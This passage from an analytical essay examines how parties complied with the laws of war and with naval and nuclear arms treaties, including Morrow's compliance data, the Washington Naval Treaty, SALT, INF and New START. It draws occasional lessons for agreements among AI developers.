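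The effects of imposing stricter duties on strong states are hard to predict. If the law barred them from using air power against enemies without air defenses, the weaker side might have less reason to hide among civilians. Or it might hide among them more, because the stronger side would have to send in ground troops, who are easier to kill. Stricter duties could also make strong states slower to start wars and weak ones quicker. Blum reaches no general verdict, but thinks duties to buy precise weapons or provide aid are more likely to help than duties to risk soldiers' lives, which a weaker enemy could more easily exploit.

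A conditional version would rely on reciprocity. The stronger side would always owe the basic duties, but it would owe the extra ones only while the weaker side kept its own duties. This gives the weaker side a reason to comply without letting either side retaliate for a massacre by committing another. It fails if the weaker side's leaders don't mind their own civilians suffering, or see that suffering as useful propaganda.

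The law could instead set a looser standard for weaker parties. In Blum's hypothetical example, weaker parties make no serious effort to spare civilians and kill six civilians for every enemy soldier. If the law allowed them a ratio of four to one, some might comply to count as lawful fighters. Those that did would kill 40 civilians for every ten soldiers instead of 60.

The gain could disappear if the lower standard also led more careful groups to kill more civilians. Suppose one such group went from killing two civilians for every soldier to killing four. For every ten soldiers it killed, 20 more civilians would die, which would cancel the gain if the first group killed the same number of soldiers. A lower standard therefore helps only if it gets enough of the worst offenders to comply without making others less careful.

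States tried something like this in 1977, when an addition to the Geneva Conventions relaxed the conditions under which irregular fighters, such as guerrillas, could count as lawful combatants. Blum writes that the only earlier condition it kept was the duty to carry weapons openly. The United States refused to ratify the agreement, partly because of this change. Shue notes that many terrorists don't follow even the weaker rule. The agreement also let some armed groups formally accept its terms, but by 2011 none had done so.

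This is some evidence against the idea that relaxing a rule will get more parties to obey it. The easier terms helped drive away a major power without clearly attracting the groups they were meant for. The evidence is limited, though, because groups that fight covertly gain so much from concealment that almost any duty to show their weapons may be too strict for them.

### Whether permission becomes approval

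A lower standard may also make the conduct it allows look acceptable. *The Legitimation of Violence* (af Jochnick and Normand, 1994) makes the best-known version of this objection. It argues that states deliberately wrote the laws of war to put military needs ahead of humanitarian ones, and that people then assume a legal war is humane, when it may only have followed technical rules.

Af Jochnick and Normand's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. The US-led coalition repeatedly cited international law and gained a reputation for fighting one of the cleanest wars in history. Yet they report that most independent studies put civilian deaths at over 100,000. They suggest that the law may even have increased the destruction by making the bombing look just. The death toll can't establish that, because we can't tell from it how the coalition would have fought without the law.

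In *Does International Humanitarian Law Confer Undue Legitimacy on Violence in War?* (Lieber Institute, 2023), Kieran Tinkler, a legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, accepts part of the objection. An attack on a military target can be lawful even if the attacker's main purpose is to kill the civilians nearby, as long as the attacker has taken all feasible precautions and the expected harm isn't excessive. Rival theories of just war would all condemn it. But armies usually defend their campaigns by appealing to law rather than morality, which suggests they expect legality to win public acceptance.

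Tinkler rejects the further claim that the law only repeats what armies would do anyway. The 1977 agreement defined and banned indiscriminate attacks in terms that went far beyond existing practice. This shows that states sometimes agree to rules that require more than their armies already do, but it doesn't show that the armies follow them.

Evidence that legality changes public opinion is thin. Tinkler notes a lack of scientific data on the question. A review in Society and Space's *The War Lawyers* criticizes a book for making a similar argument with almost no examples, and adds that legal justifications have failed to convince most of the world that US and Israeli military actions are legitimate. Blum cites an observation that the public increasingly presumes an attack is unlawful whenever it hurts civilians, which is a stricter standard than the law's. Some audiences evidently don't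 think meeting the legal minimum is enough.

Dill and Shue reply that rules "need not be in the business of blessing what they do not prohibit". A ban on attacking civilians doesn't imply that killing soldiers is right. That is logically true, but people may still hear permission as approval, so how governments describe the rule matters. Tinkler similarly warns that exaggerating the law's humanitarian purpose makes lawful violence easier to accept. Vague rules add to the problem. Kennedy's *Modern War and Modern Law* describes legal categories so "spongy" that all sides in a conflict can feel confident that the law supports them.

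Another argument is that an accepted rule can make the conduct it permits less wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji holds that all states benefit from having disciplined armies. He argues that soldiers who enlist know the law will make them targets, so they tacitly give up their right not to be killed by enemy soldiers. The encyclopedia accepts only a weaker version, in which this knowledge affects how wrong it is to kill them.

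Neither version would help an AI developer that followed a weak safety rule. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm took no part in the developers' agreement on standards and gave up no rights through it.

### What the arguments assume about obedience

All of these arguments rely on predictions, backed by little evidence, about what armies would do under different rules. Dill and Shue reason that states at war want to win and so would ignore very strict rules. Shue says that the extent to which strictness encourages violations is an empirical question, and that other factors may have the opposite effect. Blum assumes that compliance with the laws of war reduces suffering, but concedes that nobody can test this.

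Self-interest can also lead an army to choose a stricter rule, because restraint sometimes helps it win. In 2006 the US military published a counterinsurgency manual that told its forces to take greater risks to avoid killing civilians, which Blum considers stricter than the law requires. The rationale was that an operation that kills five insurgents does more harm than good if the civilian deaths it causes lead fifty more people to join the insurgency. The manual doesn't prove that soldiers followed this instruction.

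## Which laws of war armies have obeyed

The political scientist James Morrow has tried to measure what armies do under different rules. His data cover the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991, and he describes them in draft chapters for a New York University law seminar, IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009). He and his colleague Hyeran Jo split each war into pairs of enemies and scored how each side treated the other on nine issues, such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. For the First World War, for example, they scored France's treatment of German prisoners separately from Germany's treatment of French prisoners.

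They rated how serious and how common the breaches were, then combined the ratings into four levels of compliance: full, high, low and none. The scale is lenient, since an army that committed serious breaches only rarely still counts as having high compliance. Of the 947 cases in the main count, 41% show full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% none.

The table adds the two sides' levels together, so a pair of enemies scores 2 if both complied fully and 8 if neither complied at all. It leaves out declarations of war, because a country attacked without warning can't reply by breaking the same rule.

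| Issue | Pairs of enemies | Average score (2 is best, 8 is worst) | Pairs with no breach by either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 2.49 | 77% |
| Ceasefires and flags of truce | 34 | 3.29 | 38% |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 3.39 | 25% |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 3.56 | 24% |
| Cultural property | 33 | 4.18 | 3% |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 4.24 | 3% |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 4.64 | 7% |
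| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 5.09 | 2% |

The scoring exaggerates the gap between the most and least obeyed laws. When Morrow had no information about one side, he assumed that its soldiers had committed some breaches against civilians, prisoners and the wounded, but that it had not used gas. He also counted states that had no chemical weapons, because they could have made some, but left out states without aircraft when he scored bombing. Without these choices, the rules on chemical weapons would probably still score well above those on civilians. Other researchers have investigated reports of gas attacks extensively, whereas many killings of civilians go unrecorded.

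### Expectations, retaliation and control

Morrow's explanation in *Order within Anarchy* starts with what each side expects the other to do. The book contrasts two American medics who served under the same rules in the Second World War. One, on the river Roer in Germany, put on his Red Cross bib and stood in the open so that the Germans would see it, then fetched a wounded man in a wheelbarrow. The Germans shouted back that they would hold their fire, and all but one rifleman did. The other medic, on the Pacific island of Peleliu, carried a carbine and never wore a red cross, because he thought Japanese soldiers would aim at it.

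Expectations about surrender can sustain themselves. Suppose a soldier sees an enemy approaching with raised hands. Shooting does the soldier 1 unit of harm, from guilt if the surrender is real or danger if it is a trick. Holding fire does the soldier no harm if the surrender is real and 3 units if it is a trick. If the chance of a trick is *p*, holding fire does 3*p* units of harm on average, so shooting is better for the soldier when *p* is above one third. An army that expects honest surrenders will therefore accept them, which makes it safe to surrender honestly, while one that expects tricks will shoot, which gives its enemies little reason to surrender. Something like this happened in the Pacific, where some Japanese soldiers faked surrenders and US troops responded by ignoring white flags.

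A treaty can help each side know in advance which pattern to expect. By ratifying it, a government publicly signals that it means to keep the rules, and some governments that don't intend to keep them never ratify. In war, the threat of retaliation is the main backing for that signal, and the other side can retaliate only if it notices a breach and recognizes it as deliberate.

A deliberate breach is hard to recognize when individual soldiers can break a rule on their own. If troops shoot a few prisoners, the enemy can't easily tell whether they were following orders. A harsh response may start a feud that neither government wants, while no response may encourage more killing. Morrow thinks this explains the order of the issues in the table. Soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders supply it, and captains usually decide whether to sink ships, but any soldier with a rifle can kill a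 civilian.

This explanation fits everyday breaches better than the worst ones. When soldiers broke a rule against their government's policy, compliance was still high in 67% of cases. When the breaches were government policy, which better discipline would not have prevented, compliance was low or absent in 57% of cases.

### What ratification changes

Joint ratification of the relevant treaty goes with better conduct when easier and harder issues are considered separately. On the four easier issues, where individual soldiers have little scope to break the rules, pairs of enemies that had both ratified average 2.84, against 3.21 for pairs in which neither had (lower scores mean better conduct). On the other four, the averages are 4.40 and 5.09. The overall averages are almost the same, at 3.78 and 3.74, because far more of the cases in which neither side had ratified are about the easier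 issues.

Joint ratification also makes each side's conduct depend more on the other's. Controlling for the issue, the balance of power and several other factors, Morrow finds that it strengthens this reciprocity by between 28% and 162%. This can make conduct worse as well as better, because each side becomes more willing to answer serious breaches with its own. The worst average, 4.23, is for pairs in which only one side had ratified.

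*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the published version of these results, finds that democracies are more likely to comply with treaties they have ratified, while ratification makes no difference to how other governments behave. In the draft chapters, democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty have the worst record of any group. Bombing accounts for about a third of that poor record, because no treaty on it ever came into force and democracies ran most of the large bombing campaigns. If general decency restrained democracies, they should have behaved reasonably well without a treaty too.

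Armies that break a rule tend to do so early in a war. The chance that a side has broken a given rule is about 15% after a month, over 30% after six months and over 40% after a year. Once one side has broken a rule, there is about a five in six chance that the other will break it within five days. Some of these second violations may not be retaliation, because both armies may have planned to break the rule anyway.

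The timing of first breaches is some evidence against the idea that armies obey the rules until they become desperate. Morrow lists only nine cases in which the first breach came after more than a year of war and the offender went on to break the rule often or severely. In five of them neither side was winning, and in only one was the offender clearly losing. Morrow had predicted from his own theory that late breaches would come from armies close to victory, and these cases don't support that either.

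A better predictor is whether the victim could retaliate. Posner notes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that a state may break a rule if it would gain even when its enemy breaks the rule too. Morrow examined 17 cases in which a side committed frequent serious breaches early in a war, contrary to his statistical model's prediction. In at least 11 of them, the offender stood to gain even if the victim retaliated. In August 1914, for example, France seized German merchant ships while the British navy kept the German fleet in port. Reciprocity would restrain a leading AI developer just as poorly if its rivals were too far behind to threaten its position.

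Morrow found almost no sign that armies answered a breach of one rule by breaking a different one. Only 5 of 28 possible links between issues were even weakly significant, and two of those ran opposite to the expected direction. He calls this weak evidence, but it is encouraging for anyone writing several rules at once, because it suggests that a strict rule can fail without causing the modest rules beside it to fail too.

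### Prisoners in the two world wars

The treatment of prisoners shows how differently armies can behave under the same rules. These are the death rates for prisoners in the Second World War given by Morrow (2001), in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*:

| Prisoners | Captor | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Germany | around 60% |
| German | Soviet Union | 15–33% |
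| US and Commonwealth | Japan | 27% |
| US and Commonwealth | Germany | 4% |
| German | US and Commonwealth | under 1% |

Germany, Britain and the United States had all ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners. The Soviet Union had not signed it, partly because the convention let captors treat officers better than ordinary soldiers. Japan had not ratified it, though in 1942 the government said it would apply the convention with any necessary changes. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, Chilton treats Germany as the clearest illustration of the theory. Germany expected the western powers to treat captured Germans decently and reciprocated, but it did not expect this of the Soviet Union.

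That probably gives the theory too much credit. Nazi leaders regarded the war in the east as a racial and ideological struggle, and ordered their troops to execute captured Soviet political officers. Morrow dates Germany's first breach to June 22, 1941, the day the invasion began, so it can't have been a response to Soviet treatment of German prisoners. The law and the ideology both differed between the two fronts, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each mattered. The Soviet government made things worse by declaring its own captured soldiers traitors.

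The western front is better evidence that reciprocity can work, because both sides there had prisoners to protect. After the 1942 raid on Dieppe, the Germans discovered that Canadian soldiers had tied some prisoners' hands, which was against the rules. The Germans then tied the hands of Commonwealth prisoners, and the British did the same to German prisoners. These reprisals never turned into general mistreatment.

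Neutral observers helped too. The treaties allowed neutral states to inspect camps, carry mail and compile lists of prisoners, and the Red Cross often did the same work. Japan refused the Red Cross access to western prisoners in the first months of the Pacific war, and the Allies took months, in some cases years, to learn how Japan was treating them. Neutral observers could not monitor the battlefield, where surrendering soldiers were in the most danger. The United States generally obeyed the treaty in its camps even though Japan did not, but American soldiers often killed Japanese troops instead of capturing them.

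In the First World War, some captors broke the rules as soon as they held large numbers of prisoners. Morrow gives the examples of Turkey after the British surrender at Kut and Germany after its victory over Italy at Caporetto. Their earlier compliance was little evidence of how they would behave, because it had hardly been tested. Other failures resulted as much from circumstances as from intent. In late 1915 the retreating Serbian army marched around 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners over the mountains of Albania, and many of the prisoners and their captors died.

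### Why armies mostly avoided gas

The first ban on gas, a declaration of 1899, prohibited only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, Germany released chlorine from cylinders and argued that this was legal because cylinders are not projectiles. Within 18 months Germany, Britain and France were all firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly prohibited.

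The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned any use of poison gas in war, with no exception for small amounts, military targets or emergencies. The rules on protecting civilians are looser and rely on a vague test of excessive harm. Yet armies have obeyed the gas ban much better than the rules on civilians.

The ban on gas seems to conflict with the claim that competitors ignore strict rules and follow modest ones. But a rule can be strict because it allows no exceptions or because it requires parties to give up a lot. The ban on gas is strict in the first sense. If gas was not worth much to most armies, the ban may have required them to give up little.

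The ban was also less demanding than it sounds. The 1925 protocol didn't stop states from making or storing gas, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so for them it banned only first use.

Armies may have obeyed the ban on gas partly because gas had little military value. Once soldiers had masks, it rarely gave an attacker more than a brief advantage. But it was useful against troops without protection. Japan used it extensively in China from 1937, and Iraq used it in the 1980s to stop larger Iranian forces, although both Iraq and Iran had joined the protocol.

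Even a fairly clear rule can be broken when breaking it is more valuable than obeying it, as happened in submarine warfare. International rules restricted attacks on unarmed merchant ships, and naval commanders had good control over their submarines. Yet the United States began attacking Japanese merchant ships without restriction within days of Pearl Harbor, which gave it an enormous advantage. It was vulnerable to retaliation because it had to supply its own forces across the Pacific, but Japan didn't wage a similar submarine campaign.

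Fear of retaliation also fits the evidence on gas. At least one side used chemical or biological weapons in 23 of Morrow's 102 pairs, and in 14 of those the other side did not. Japan used gas against China, which had no chemical weapons to retaliate with. In Europe, Britain and Germany both had large stocks in the Second World War, and neither used them on the battlefield. The United States held back too, although it had not ratified the protocol. When deterrence failed and both sides used these weapons, as happened in nine pairs, the average score was 5.89, worse than for any other issue on which both sides broke the rules.

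A clear line makes retaliation easier to organize. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that when many agreements are possible, people settle on one that stands out. A ban on all gas stands out, unlike a limit on the amount, and an army that finds gas in its trenches doesn't have to decide whether the amount was excessive. Morrow adds that clear lines matter most when the parties can't see each other well. They can then ignore small or doubtful breaches and respond to large ones, as long as both agree on what counts as large.

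Morrow's statistics give this only limited support. When both sides had ratified a treaty, they responded about as strongly to legally doubtful breaches as to clear ones. But only ten of these cases involved legally doubtful breaches, so the test is weak. Germany's use of gas cylinders in 1915 is more persuasive evidence, because it shows that a government can exploit a gap in a rule's wording and that little of the rule may be left soon afterward.

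Some scholars, including the political scientist Richard Price, argue that a moral taboo has also restrained armies. Iraq publicly denied using gas while using it, which suggests that its leaders expected condemnation, though they may only have feared losing foreign support. Conscience alone seldom kept an army obeying the laws of war once its enemy was breaking them badly. When one side still complied, it usually had little ability to retaliate. The main exceptions are a few armies that continued to treat enemy wounded properly.

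These explanations are hard to separate because gas had nearly all the relevant features. It was of limited use, the enemy could retaliate with it, the line between using it and not using it was clear, commanders controlled the supply, and many people found it horrifying. With only eight issues to compare, we can't say how much each feature contributed. I think that a total ban is easier to keep than a partial one when both require giving up a similar advantage, but that a clear line isn't enough to sustain a rule that one side can gain by breaking.

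### Gas in recent wars

The same pattern has mostly continued since Morrow's data end. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and UN inspectors confirmed its use. Under threat of US air strikes, Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. International investigators later blamed Syrian forces for further attacks with chlorine and sarin. They also found that Islamic State, an armed group that had joined no treaty, had used mustard gas.

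Chilton infers from Morrow's theory that if ratification is useful because it reveals which governments intend to comply, then forcing a government to ratify makes the signal less informative. This fits Syria well. Pressuring it to join led to the destruction of most of its known weapons, but other countries could not take its membership as evidence that the attacks would stop. The rebels had no comparable way to retaliate.

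The dispute in Ukraine involves tear gas, which the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use but forbids as a method of warfare. In May 2024 the US government accused Russia of using both tear gas and chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent. Russia denied it. In November the body that oversees the convention reported finding tear gas in samples from a Ukrainian trench, without saying who had used it. The convention's rule is otherwise simple, but for tear gas it depends on who is using it and why, much as the 1899 declaration depended on how an army delivered its gas.

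Chilton also doubts how far Morrow's results apply today. Nearly every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so ratification no longer shows which states are willing to comply. And most recent wars have been civil wars, which Morrow did not study.

### Whether treaties have protected civilians

A second statistical study, *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006), is much less encouraging about the law. It examined wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and counted the civilians each side killed intentionally. It found no evidence that members of the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians than other states, even when the members were democracies or both sides had joined.

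Strategy was a much better predictor of civilian killing. States killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas and when they had expansive aims such as conquest. Valentino and colleagues conclude that armies kill enemy civilians when they think it will force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. Ethnic and religious differences between the sides did not explain how many civilians they killed.

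The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Morrow combines eight issues, while Valentino and colleagues study only the treatment of civilians. Morrow's theory predicts that armies are least likely to obey the law on this issue, because every soldier can break it and the victims usually can't retaliate. The studies also measure different things. A treaty could improve the treatment of wounded enemies, or limit looting, without reducing the number of civilians a government decides to kill.

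Comparing members with non-members could miss some effects of the law. If a treaty changed what all governments considered acceptable, including those that never joined, the two groups would look alike. The selection problem also applies here, because membership partly reflects what a state expects to need in war. Wallace finds in *Regulating Conflict* that states with past experience of war were more reluctant to ratify the 1949 Geneva Conventions and their later additions, whether they had won or lost. He suggests that they wanted to keep their options open for the next war.

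Still, the finding is hard to dismiss, because it concerns deliberate killing, the conduct the law condemns most clearly. The ban on targeting civilians is reasonably clear and has great moral force, but governments violated it when they expected a military benefit.

Governments may sometimes have misjudged the benefit of breaking these rules. Belanger estimates in a statistical analysis that armies that complied better than their enemies tended to achieve better results in war on eight of the nine issues, including the treatment of civilians and the bombing of cities, but not ceasefires. Armies already winning may find restraint easier, which could account for part of the result. But if compliance itself also improved results, then some armies have broken these rules against their own interest, and showing commanders that atrocities don't help them win might protect civilians better than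 another treaty.

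## Naval and nuclear arms treaties

Arms treaties limit what states build in peacetime, so they resemble AI agreements more closely than the laws of war do. A government or AI developer that secretly builds more than it agreed to may gain a lead before its rivals notice. The naval and nuclear treaties of the past century also differed greatly in how much they required.

### The battleship limits of 1922

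After the First World War, Japan and the United States were expanding their navies, and Britain could not afford to keep up. In February 1922 the three countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It mainly limited battleships and battle cruisers, the most powerful warships of the time.

The Washington Naval Treaty (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) set long-term limits on capital ships of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers could weigh up to 27,000 tons, although each country could build two of up to 33,000. Cruisers and other smaller warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their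 number.

The treaty required the three largest navies to dispose of every capital ship not on an agreed list, including unfinished ones. With a few exceptions, it also barred all signatories from starting new capital ships for ten years. The United States gave up 15 older battleships and stopped work on 13 unfinished capital ships, two of which it turned into carriers. Each country reported the weight and dimensions of its new capital ships and carriers to the others, and there were no inspectors.

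How much of this would have happened without the treaty is disputed. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, argues that the treaty mostly ratified decisions governments had already made. Britain was cutting its naval budget on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years, and the US Congress wanted to save money too. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, admitted that his country had no chance of building the fleet it had planned.

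But Costlow also quotes a message from Japanese naval officials that suggests otherwise. They considered a fleet 70% the size of the American one "absolutely mandatory", yet they accepted 60% because they expected a much fiercer building race if the talks failed. The treaty's depth should therefore be judged against what each country would have built in that race, and by that standard it was probably deep. The officials also knew that Japan would lose such a race, so the capacity of American shipyards gave Japan a reason to accept the treaty and, for some years, to keep it.

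### Which ships broke the treaty

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* calls this the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. It reports that one Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each 20% heavier than announced. The table uses slightly lower figures from ship histories.

| Ship | Completed | Limit (tons) | Approximate actual weight (tons) | Excess | Did the treaty apply? |
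|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, US carriers | 1927 | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% | Yes |
| *Gorizia*, Italian cruiser | 1931 | 10,000 | 11,700 | 17% | Yes |
| *Atago*, Japanese cruiser | 1932 | 10,000 | 11,350 | 14% | Yes |
| *Yamato*, Japanese battleship | 1941 | 35,000 | 64,000 | 83% | No |

Downs and colleagues wrongly count the *Yamato* as a breach. Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required in December 1934, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The treaty ended for all its members on December 31, 1936, and Japan did not begin building the *Yamato* until November 1937. Without the *Yamato*, no excess in the table is above 17%.

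The American carriers are a less clear case. The treaty let countries add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when they rebuilt existing ships. The US Navy applied this allowance to ships it was still building. That reading was doubtful, but the other signatories did not challenge it.

In August 1936 a fuel explosion forced the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* into dry dock at Gibraltar, where British officials examined it and concluded that it was over the treaty limit. Britain made no formal complaint. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics made it reluctant to respond to the ones it suspected.

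### What the treaty achieved anyway

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the treaty and its successors suppressed competition in large warships until the mid-1930s because these ships were hard to hide. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would notice an extra one long before it was ready. The British Admiralty accepted that it could not detect small excesses in weight, but it expected to notice large ones.

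The members of the Washington Naval Treaty kept its strict limit on capital ships for more than a decade, but some cheated on its looser rule for cruisers, which capped their size but not their number. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if countries obeyed modest rules more reliably than strict ones. The capital ship limit probably held better because rivals could see violations more easily, although tight budgets also made it easier to accept.

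Competition moved to the ships that the treaty did not limit. Japan built fast, heavily armed cruisers as substitutes for battleships, and several navies improved their destroyers and submarines. A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to some smaller warships. A rule that limited only the size of AI training runs could similarly lead developers to put more effort into getting better models from the same computing power.

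Costlow's more serious criticism is that the treaty made its most faithful members complacent. Britain and the United States often built fewer ships than it allowed, partly because they expected further cuts, and they were slow to rearm after Japan gave notice. In September 1941 a Japanese government document argued for going to war soon, before the US Navy could pull ahead. But the treaty did not require its members to stay below its limits, or to delay rearming after a rival gave two years' notice that it would leave.

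### SALT, which left room for existing plans

The first nuclear arms limits required much less. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States wasn't building any at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both could add submarine-launched missiles, and the agreement did little to stop either side from improving its weapons.

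SALT II, signed in 1979, required cuts in the number of launchers and bombers, but it let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40% by 1985. Downs and colleagues calculate that the total number of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles allowed on bombers, could rise by 50% to 70%. They quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who noted a "remarkable compatibility" between the limits and what both sides already planned to build. The US Senate never approved SALT II, yet both governments largely observed it until 1986, which is not surprising given how little it constrained them.

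SALT limited launchers partly because satellites could count them. Coe and Vaynman contrast SALT I with a similar freeze proposed in 1964, which failed because neither side could yet check the other's forces well enough from outside. But satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and the number of warheads kept growing.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the two countries also signed in 1972, is harder to dismiss as shallow. It stopped both from building nationwide missile defenses and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that it lasted because it served several purposes at once. Supporters could see it as a step toward disarmament, a way to make war less likely, or a source of advantage over the other side. Rivals may therefore keep a rule even if they never agree on what it is for. But missile defenses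 worked poorly in 1972, so it is hard to say how much either side gave up.

### Deep cuts at the end of the Cold War

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed about 1,850 Soviet missiles and 850 American ones.

These missiles were much harder to count than silos, because crews could move them at night on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would learn the weaknesses of weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would expose stealth technology and other secrets to Soviet spies.

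In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for permanent access to only one missile factory. It also devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew that this system could miss some violations. Coe and Vaynman say the treaty became possible because of this system and because Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

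START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991, went further than SALT. Downs and colleagues put its cuts at about 30% of the missiles and bombers it covered and 40% of the warheads, though its counting rules left out some weapons. The two sides exchanged data on their forces and on missile tests. Inspectors could visit bases and count the warheads on selected missiles.

Neither treaty had formal penalties, so both look like counterexamples to the argument that deep agreements need strong enforcement, but Downs and colleagues are unsure whether to count them. The cuts look deep compared with Soviet plans from the Cold War, but the government that made those plans was disappearing. Downs and colleagues liken that comparison to judging NATO by how much better Germany behaved as a member than during the Second World War.

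This objection is stronger for START than for the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union broke up five months after START was signed, and Russia could hardly have afforded to keep the whole Soviet arsenal. The INF Treaty was signed two years before the Berlin Wall fell, and both sides had recently been deploying the missiles it banned. Costlow attributes the treaty to politics, because the American approach changed little between 1983 and 1987, while the Soviet Union had gained a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. That may explain why the treaty became possible, but Gorbachev would have had less reason to scrap these missiles if the United States had kept its own, so the treaty probably changed what both sides did.

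Better relations also reduced interest in treaties. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) recounts that in the 1990s many former advocates of binding arms control came to prefer voluntary transparency and joint projects as ways to reduce nuclear dangers. The deepest cuts were easiest to make as the rivalry that had made them urgent faded. If AI developers wait for their own rivalry to fade before agreeing to strict limits, they may act too late.

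### How the nuclear treaties ended

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. In August 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe its own moratorium on deploying them.

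New START replaced START in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Russia was already below both limits when the treaty took effect, with 1,537 warheads and 521 missiles and bombers. The United States had 1,800 and 882, so it had to make cuts. Russia's early compliance is an example of the selection problem because it required no cuts.

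Costlow suggests that New START may have pushed Russia toward the shorter-range missiles that the INF Treaty banned. The dates don't fit well, because US intelligence officials believe that Russia began developing the disputed missile in the mid-2000s, several years before New START existed.

The treaty was still useful for what it revealed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits it and earlier agreements with making the rivalry more stable and predictable. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) described widespread relief when the two governments extended the treaty in 2021, though other analysts were already warning of a crisis in arms control.

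Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would still respect the limits on numbers. It was thus willing to promise to keep limits it found easy to meet, but refused the inspections that would have let the United States check. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

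### When inspection reveals too much

Arms control agreements are rare, even though rivals could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power at a lower cost. Coe and Vaynman note that military spending took about 2.2% of the world's economic output in 2016. They argue that agreements are rare because inspectors who check compliance may also learn things that would help their own side win a war. They find the usual explanation, that each rival fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can show that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

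Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In slightly simplified notation, the first state will keep its promise not to arm if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \delta\lambda G - k$$

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *S* is the two sides' combined savings from a deal. *G* is how much better off the cheating side would be if it armed than if it was caught and punished, *k* is the cost of trying, and *δ* is the discount factor. The left side of the inequality is the most the cheating side can expect to lose through exposure, and the right side is its expected gain.

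The need for monitoring can grow quickly as *G* rises. In an invented example, *δ* is 0.99, *λ* is 10%, *S* is 4 and *k* is 0.2. If *G* is 10, the other side must have at least an 11% chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If *G* doubles to 20, the minimum rises to 39%.

Spies and satellites may reveal enough to catch cheating, as they did for battleships and missile silos. Otherwise the state has to allow inspections. If these reveal too much, the other side may do better by attacking or starting an arms race than by keeping the deal. No agreement is possible when catching cheating requires inspections that reveal more than the state can safely show.

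In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspections would immediately expose a side that cheated, leaving it no better off than if there had been no agreement.

One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites inspectors most wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. American officials mistook his obstruction for a sign that he was hiding weapons, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

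Hiding military weakness can matter as much to a government as hiding strength. Between the world wars, governments never agreed to limit armies or air forces, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers. Checking such limits would have required inspectors, which Britain opposed because they would have seen how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to protect it against Germany.

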